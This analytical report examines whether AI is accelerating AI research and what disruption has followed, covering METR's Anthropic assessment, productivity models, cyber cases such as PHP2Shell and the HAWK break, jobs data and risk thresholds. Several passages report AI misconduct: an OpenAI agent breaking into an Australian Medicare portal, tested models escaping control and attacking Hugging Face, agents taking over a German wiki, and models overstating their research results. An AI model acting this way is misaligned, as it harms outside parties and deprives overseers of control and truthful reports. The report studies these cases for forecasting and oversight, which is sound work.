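The same problem arises with choosing research questions, negotiating or managing people, where there is hardly any record to extrapolate from. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. Much of an expert's value over a year comes from decisions that depend on one another and on results that arrive months later. Testing a model on that kind of work takes about as long as the work itself, so the developer will probably have replaced the model by the time the results are in.

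## How much does AI speed up the making of better AI?

AI gave little help to AI research during the period that past trends cover. If that help is now large and growing, projections for December 2027 that extend those trends will be too low. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let outsiders examine its internal records in 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to study Anthropic from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny, they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they neither had access to those models nor asked to try them. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member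 had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

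The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later growth look faster by comparison. The unreleased models, however, make a lasting change more plausible. They continued the faster trend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that, with public models alone, one could describe the data as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by the old pace.

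Readers can check little beyond the index. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market flotation, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company about to float may want to look fast to investors but not too fast to regulators, so its choice of what to disclose is hard to interpret.

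Comparing the public and private versions of one Anthropic document gives some idea of what the redactions hide. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The two estimates were therefore closer than the public wording suggested, but METR's is not independent confirmation because it relied on Anthropic's data.

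### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

At the time of the assessment, AI was mostly helping people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but they could try far more ideas with AI writing the code.

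If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues get the same figure and calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Tadepalli argues that METR's 80% leaves out the extra compute that researchers need to test their extra ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but compute for experiments is separate. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company responds by giving them K times as much compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, with 55% of the speedup attributed to labour and 45% to compute. Applying this split to METR's figure reduces AI's share from 80% to 44% and attributes the other 36%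 to compute. On this accounting, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of only 2^0.44, or about 1.36.

The argument assumes that a company can get more compute without paying an ever higher price for each additional chip. That is doubtful, because it eventually has to take chips from customers or training runs. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a digest of Tadepalli's post on Barlark, a site with articles written by an AI model, reports his answer that AI would get the full 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

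AI also seems to deserve credit for the extra compute of the past year, since Anthropic would have had less reason to buy it otherwise. Counting it this way is less helpful for a forecast, because a company can't keep raising the share of its chips that it uses for experiments forever.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

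Take the earlier round figures for effective compute, with training compute growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold. If compute keeps growing at the same rate and overall progress has to double, efficiency gains must come x times as fast:

2 × (ln 4 + ln 6) = ln 4 + x × ln 6

x = 2 + ln 4/ln 6 ≈ 2.8

The factor is greater than two because better methods have to make up for the part of progress that did not speed up. Cotra estimates the factor at about 2.5 to 3.

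Researchers also need experiments to find better methods. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use to combine two inputs, and gives labour and experiments equal weight:

pace of efficiency gains = constant × labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour must speed up by a factor of 2.8 squared, or about 7.7. Cotra gives a rough range of 4 to 9 to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to perhaps 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The table applies the first two steps to other estimates of the speed-up due to AI.

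| Overall progress | Efficiency gains | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 1.7 times as fast | 2.2 times | 5.0 times |
| 2 times as fast | 2.8 times | 7.7 times |
| 3 times as fast | 4.5 times | 21 times |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 could therefore mean anything from a useful assistant to a complete change in how the laboratory works. A tenfold increase in Cotra's sense would mean that researchers think, read, talk and do everything else ten times as fast, which would be worth much more than having ten times as many colleagues.

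The first step depends on the growth rates. If training compute only doubled each year, efficiency gains would have to come 2.4 times as fast and labour would have to speed up 5.7 times. If efficiency had been improving only 1.9-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's experiments, the factors would be 4.2 and 17. A 17-fold labour speedup seems too high to be credible, which may be reason to doubt that the 1.9-fold rate applies to the leading companies.

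Cotra also has to assume that when the index rises twice as fast, effective compute is growing twice as fast. That is true only if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. Lewis's objection to the index applies here, because if its units are uneven, steady progress could appear to double in speed.

The exact weights in the Cobb-Douglas formula matter much less than the assumption about experiment compute. Raising labour's exponent from 0.5 to 0.55 lowers the required speed-up from 7.7 to 6.4. If Anthropic increased that compute in step with labour, both would have to rise only 2.8-fold. Anyone who accepts Tadepalli's argument should therefore doubt that researchers are working ten times as fast, even if METR is right about the doubling.

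### Lines of code and what staff say

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR whose colleagues partly disagree, estimated what this implies for useful research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and nothing else became faster, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output.

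In Kwa's example, total output comes to between 2.75 and 2.91 times the old level, whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other kinds of research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their time coding, so an eightfold increase in code implies that coding became up to 23 times faster. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a speed-up of about five times is enough to produce the same increase. Kwa lowers the central estimate to 2.5 because AI probably helps less with important code than with unimportant code.

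The number eight is the weak point in Kwa's estimate, because AI may write more lines of code for the same purpose. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range would lower Kwa's estimate to about two. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing one experiment, perhaps sometimes just because they enjoy it. These programs may add little to research.

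If Kwa's figure of 2.5 is right, Cotra's steps imply that efficiency gains would come 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. This result is for the spring, not October, and excludes any help outside coding. It is still well below METR's estimate. Kwa's own conversion gives higher numbers, with the pace of progress doubling at a labour speed-up of about 3.5, because it applies the formula to research and development as a whole without separating out the growth of training compute.

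Staff estimates are much higher and harder to interpret. In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic employees was a fourfold increase in their output. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. Cotra finds it striking that this roughly matches the derived figure of 10, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

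*My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a survey of the situation at the start of April, explains why people's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work tend to be too high. Asked how much longer their current work would take without AI, people might say 3 to 20 times as long, but they forget that they have switched to tasks where AI helps most. A better question is how much faster they would have to work without AI to be willing to give it up. For engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, the post estimated a factor of about 1.6, which it converted into only 1.15 to 1.2 for overall AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the speed-up in a similar way and calls a true factor of four very unlikely.

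Other surveys support this caution. Participants in a METR survey published in May reported a median threefold speed-up but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times (METR expects speed to overstate value). In a separate review that month, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Developers in the 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Today's models are far better and their users more experienced, so people may no longer overestimate the speed-up, but they are evidently poor at measuring their own speed.

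### Can agents do the research themselves?

Experiments with agents avoid the problem of self-reports. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They had already seen the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could invent one.

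Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but this split between engineering and results fits what METR heard at Anthropic, that AI had removed much of the work of implementing an idea.

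Agents did much better when the target was precise. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had them work as researchers at Anthropic on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* reports that the agents reduced all ten, and that their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Because someone had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them, the agents could try many remedies and keep the ones that worked.

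A measurable target is evidently not enough, since Epoch AI's task had one too. Repairing a known fault in a small model may be easier than finding a training method that beats good existing ones. The models and budgets also differed, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Researchers also have to choose which ideas to test. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton collected 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked models which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. In Sarah Wang's rerun, published in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The drop from 60% may be noise, but the results show no sign of the rapid improvement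 seen in mathematics.

This is a problem for the tenfold estimate. If AI made most of a researcher's work instantaneous but left the rest at its old speed, a 7.7-fold speed-up would require the rest to have taken no more than 13% of the researcher's time. Judging ideas, discussing results and deciding what to do next presumably took more than that. But running many experiments can partly replace judgement. A team with enough chips to test ten ideas in a day has less need to know beforehand which one is best. So AI could still speed up research a lot even if the models have poor taste, but the speed-up would then depend more on compute for experiments.

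### When does acceleration compound?

Faster progress produces better AI, which may speed up research again, but it also leaves harder problems to solve. The acceleration compounds if each advance increases research capacity more than it increases the work needed for the next one, and fades if it doesn't.

Eth and Davidson (2025) examine this condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. In a simple version, AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets those chips do twice as much research. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, go as follows:

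| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 58 months | 18 years |

In the first row, the time between doublings keeps shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity after about 19 months. Some physical limit would stop a real system before that. Whether r is above or below 1 matters greatly for the outcome, but nobody has measured it precisely enough to say which is true of AI research.

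The condition is stricter if chips limit experiments. Suppose labour and experiment compute have equal weight in research input, and only labour grows with better software. Each doubling of efficiency then raises research input by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, and r has to exceed 2 for the acceleration to continue. People who expect it to continue can answer that better training methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This would move the threshold for r back towards 1, except for experiments that have to be very large to be informative.

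People still do much of the research today, so the immediate question is whether AI's help is growing fast enough to sustain faster progress. Suppose that, at the old pace, combined research input had to double every year to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If efficiency gains come 2.8 times as fast, that input has to grow 6.8-fold a year. Hiring and ordinary compute growth still only double it, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of 3.4. This requires AI's speed-up of labour to grow nearly twelvefold a year, or about 23% a month, just to keep progress at twice the old pace.

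A single improvement in tools would therefore produce a burst of progress that gradually faded. Three months of growth at 23% a month would raise the required speed-up from 7.7 to 14, roughly in line with Cotra's allowance for harder ideas. If the staff figures of 4 in March and 12 in October measured the same thing, AI's help grew by about 17% a month, but they came from different questions and are weak evidence anyway. A survey taken on one date cannot measure how fast AI's help is growing, which is the useful quantity.

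Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best people, within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that each model helps enough to overcome the extra difficulty. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He then expects automated research to fit so much progress into one year that AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030.

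### The case for bottlenecks

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes two ways the feedback could fail even after AI takes over much of the research. New algorithms may become too hard to find, or improvements may depend on computing power that companies cannot expand quickly. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) is also sceptical.

Some inventions only become valuable in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory a model needs while reading its input. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, which already had enough memory, so its benefit was not obvious. It became crucial as models grew. Even a large number of automated researchers might discard such a method if they only had enough chips for small experiments.

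Past growth in compute may also have made software progress look faster than it would have been on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain might come from using a few such methods at ever larger scale, and that better data, rather than new algorithms, might account for most software progress. Changing some statistical assumptions can alter existing estimates nearly tenfold. A large error in the sixfold figure would carry over into any calculation that starts from it, including Cotra's.

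In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) replies that the effect is real but probably small, given how companies are likely to measure progress. Davidson imagines a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Someone who compared only these two scales would credit software with a large gain that mostly came from scale. But if the benefit rises evenly on a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase in compute raises it by only about 17%. A company that measures its progress every few months would therefore see little distortion from one such method, although the distortions from several would add up.

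Eth and Davidson consider another obstacle, training time. A new idea has to wait for the next large run, and those take months. But a developer can choose a shorter run. With a fixed set of chips and a fixed deadline, starting the run later leaves less computing time but allows better methods. The best compromise is a run of about 6.7 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, and about 2.4 months if it improves at 2.8 times that pace. The shorter run uses less than half the compute, so training time still slows progress, but it does not put a fixed limit on the pace.

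METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. This is probably the most important evidence against the sceptics, but it is also among the hardest for outsiders to examine, because Anthropic redacted the analysis. Tadepalli considers METR's finding consistent with the compute argument, since Anthropic can keep buying chips and moving them to experiments for another year. Kwa notes that compute is tripling annually. With an exponent of 0.45, that alone multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year, so the simple model's assumption of a fixed stock of chips fits Anthropic very poorly.

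The disagreement is therefore partly about time spans. Over a year, a company with growing revenue can relieve a shortage of experiments by spending more. Over several years of compounding progress, research demand for chips could outgrow supply, and the value of r would matter much more. Davidson asks AI companies to publish measurements of their algorithmic progress that would help estimate r.

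## What disruption has followed so far, and could it accelerate?

Disruption here means change that comes faster than institutions can adapt to it. A hospital that spends five years replacing its records system may change a great deal without much disruption. But a software flaw is disruptive if attackers can use it three days before operators can fix it, even if little else changes. Faster AI progress therefore causes more disruption only if its effects speed up more than the response does.

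A new AI ability takes several steps to have an effect. A company has to release the model or use it internally, and the model has to be cheap enough for the work. People then have to adopt it, and organisations usually have to rearrange their work before they gain much. Competitors, regulators and courts respond last. An attacker can skip most of these steps, because breaking into a server doesn't require a manager's approval or a new workflow. We therefore expect effects to appear sooner in computer security than in employment.

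### Security

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The head start lasted about nine weeks, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

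Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing a program that exploits it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

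The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage may be that it saves people time by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws are dangerous.

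Defenders had a harder time in October with two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of them back to 2024, when a developer noticed the underlying memory problem while fixing something else. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it at the time. The security team had several possible fixes, but each risked breaking existing software or creating new problems. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled repeatedly for months. The foundation calls this "a structural failure".

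On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported that attackers could exploit the problem. The foundation made it the top priority, and fixes came out on 21 October, 71 days later. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did. AI may have found the working attack before attackers did, but a person had found the first signs of the problem two years earlier.

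Details leaked the day before the release. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports of what followed. Amazon found that someone had tried the attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the fix, and it saw several working demonstrations in the last twelve hours. Administrators took many sites offline as a precaution. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and whether it had installed.

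The damage seems to have been much smaller than people feared. Arghire (2026) reports mass activity soon after the release in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, but the security firm Wiz saw only a limited number of attempts in its data. One explanation is that the attack has to reach the same slot in a server's memory twice, which is difficult on a busy site where other requests keep changing the order. The worst case Tsai lists is an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that took full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. The small number of known victims doesn't settle this, because the warnings and shutdowns probably prevented some attacks.

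AI has also increased the defenders' workload. Between July and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch. The team is small, and *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes it as a mix of volunteers and paid developers with limited time.

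In cryptography, defenders have had more warning. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, designed to withstand quantum computers. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that Mythos Preview took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find an attack that halved HAWK's key strength. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, divides that work by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and HAWK's designers withdrew the candidate the next day. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) confirms that the finding affected no system in use.

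People had already done much of the work. Daan van Gent, who had been working on an attack, judges in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that only one modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week, so the AI may have brought HAWK's withdrawal forward by only days, although nobody can know whether that person would have finished as quickly without it.

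The record for factoring RSA numbers rose just as abruptly. RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can find the two prime numbers multiplied to make a key. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September using its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September using Claude. The agents adapted existing free software to run on graphics chips and used machines that would otherwise have been idle, but they did not invent a new factoring method.

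A standard rough formula for the running time of the best known method implies that 896 bits takes about seven times as much work as 829, and 1024 bits about 30 times as much as 896. Weis warned that many organisations with large fleets of chips could now break 1024-bit keys. More than a decade ago, US standards required agencies to stop creating signatures with such keys, so the danger is mainly to old equipment that nobody has updated.

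### Work

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026). They used monthly records from ADP, a US payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at a time. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compared employment in the groups for workers of different ages.

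The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and about 4% even in the occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

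Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Employment declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is harder to explain by rising interest rates or remote work, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues still caution that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. It is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.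 That is surprisingly early if AI is the main cause, because ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of that year.

Two national institutions reached more cautious conclusions. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

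The French and American results can be reconciled, because a fall in hiring takes a long time to show up in total headcount. Suppose a tenth of an occupation's staff are young, and a fifth of those young workers were hired in the past year. If employers hire 10% fewer young workers, the number of young workers falls by 2% in a year and total headcount by only 0.2%. Few surveys could detect such a small change. The Stanford study tracked young workers separately for three and a half years, so it had a much better chance of finding an effect.

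The Canadian result is a more direct challenge, because if youth hiring falls in every kind of job, a weak economy is a likelier cause than AI. The Stanford study compares exposed jobs with others to try to remove such general declines, and a large gap remains. That gap could be real in the United States but small or absent in Canada, where firms may have adopted AI differently. The ADP sample could also exaggerate it. The studies also infer AI's influence from the kind of job rather than from what each employer did with AI. This is a weakness because many employers in a highly exposed occupation may hardly use the technology.

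### Business

The share of American workers who use AI has approached 50%, according to surveys from 2024 and 2025 that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Such surveys can count someone who has a chatbot write one email a month the same as a programmer who works with agents all day. Revenue is a better measure of how much people value the tools, because customers have to keep paying.

By Todd's figures, the leading AI companies' combined revenue has grown faster each year, partly because Anthropic makes up a larger share of it. That shift alone can greatly speed up combined growth, even if neither company grows faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If OpenAI grew 3.5-fold every year and Anthropic tenfold, with Anthropic starting at a tenth of their combined revenue, the total would grow about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold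 in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

Anthropic's revenue growth did speed up in early 2026, however. Revenue tripled in the first three months, an annual rate of 81-fold. Todd thought this could not last because there was not enough computing power to serve so many customers. Rental prices for AI chips had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but they had just risen by 30% in four months. Higher prices are a sign of strong demand, but they also slow adoption by customers who can't afford to pay more. Many customers still can afford it, since Todd estimated that an agent could do an hour-long coding task for about $0.30, compared with $30 for a person.

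### Harm caused by agents

Some of the disruption in 2026 came from agents that nobody had told to attack anything. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that investigators had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information.

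The response took much longer than the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails released by the Australian government. OpenAI had noted the incident by 12 August, in a review of billions of training and test runs, and emailed a public address for security tips on 10 September. Staff saw the message a day later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email. The public heard on 24 September, 97 days after the breach. The government ordered an urgent review and plans a law on AI safety in 2027.

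In July, several models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it. Outside researchers then found more affected websites, and Fortune (2026) notes concern about whether companies know what their agents are doing. The known harm from these incidents is modest, but regulators can't respond to incidents that even the developer hasn't noticed.

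### Does slow adoption limit the speed?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will unfold over decades even if the models improve quickly. They treat inventing a method, building products with it, adopting those products, and the slow spread through an economy as separate stages. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and production lines and retrained their workers.

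They also argue that headline adoption figures are misleading. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm, as in medicine, because organisations and regulators require evidence of reliability, which a more capable model doesn't provide by itself.

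The main reply is that agents, unlike electric motors, can do some of the work of adoption, such as connecting a model to old software, cleaning up data, rewriting instructions and training staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected early models to take companies a lot of work to integrate, but thought that an agent able to work like a remote employee would fit into existing jobs much more easily. The economic effects could then arrive suddenly.

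How much agents can speed up AI adoption depends on how much of the work they can do. Suppose a company needs five years to adopt AI fully, with two years of technical work followed by three of negotiation, approval, retraining and building trust. If agents make the technical work ten times as fast, the total falls only to 3.2 years, because the rest still takes three. A new company without old software or existing staff might skip much of that, so competition from new companies could speed up adoption more than better tools do inside old ones. Courts and public hospitals rarely face new competitors, so they are mostly shielded from this pressure.

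The PHP case fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well. AI quickly found ways to exploit the problem, but the fix had stalled because people could not agree on what it should be. The RSA records fit the reply better. Nobody had to approve the work, and the agents adapted old software to new chips, a tedious job similar to much of the technical work of adoption.

### Signs of acceleration

Disruption would be accelerating if each generation of models had its effects sooner after release than the one before, while institutions took as long as before to respond. Nobody has published measurements of these times across generations, though the available figures cover parts of the picture.

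| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in leading AI companies' revenue | 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 | 8-fold a year in early 2026 |
| Widening of the employment gap for young US workers | 5.6 points a year, November 2022 to July 2025 | 4.4 points a year, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations | 2025 baseline | 2.4 times the baseline in April 2026, 3.6 times in May |

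Revenue shows the clearest sign of acceleration, although part of that acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies, and the figures stop in the spring. The employment gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later, slightly more slowly than before, while the models improved greatly. It would be a clear change if the gap widened faster, spread to experienced workers, or began to come from dismissals as well as reduced hiring.

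Agent incidents are harder to count. Most known cases are from 2026, but companies also began looking for them that year, and searching old records will turn up incidents whether or not they are becoming more common. A fixed reporting rule and a record of the hours agents worked would help show whether the rate is rising.

The rise in recorded flaws is a sign of faster discovery, and possibly of safer software, since organisations usually record a flaw in order to fix it. The number of successful attacks and the time defenders have to prevent them would be better measures of disruption. In the PHP case, the first confirmed break-in was on a decoy server on 24 October, three days after the fix came out. Many real servers were still running outdated versions at the time.

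## How do developers and governments judge the risk of acceleration?

If AI research speeds up too much, institutions may not have time to respond. AI companies and governments therefore try to set thresholds in advance that would trigger extra precautions. People have not yet agreed on what to measure, which they need to do for the thresholds to work.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic considers its threshold crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest earlier sustained rate and AI is plausibly the cause. The second condition matters because progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration, almost a doubling, to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. People had invented the new method used to train those models.

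Because the threshold is set relative to the fastest earlier rate of progress, it also rises after every burst. If the pace since April 2024 is the baseline, progress would now have to be nearly four times as fast as it was before that date to meet the threshold.

Anthropic has said that it may soon meet the threshold. Its August 2026 risk report stated that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read both the public report and a less certain private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be right because the threshold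 is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

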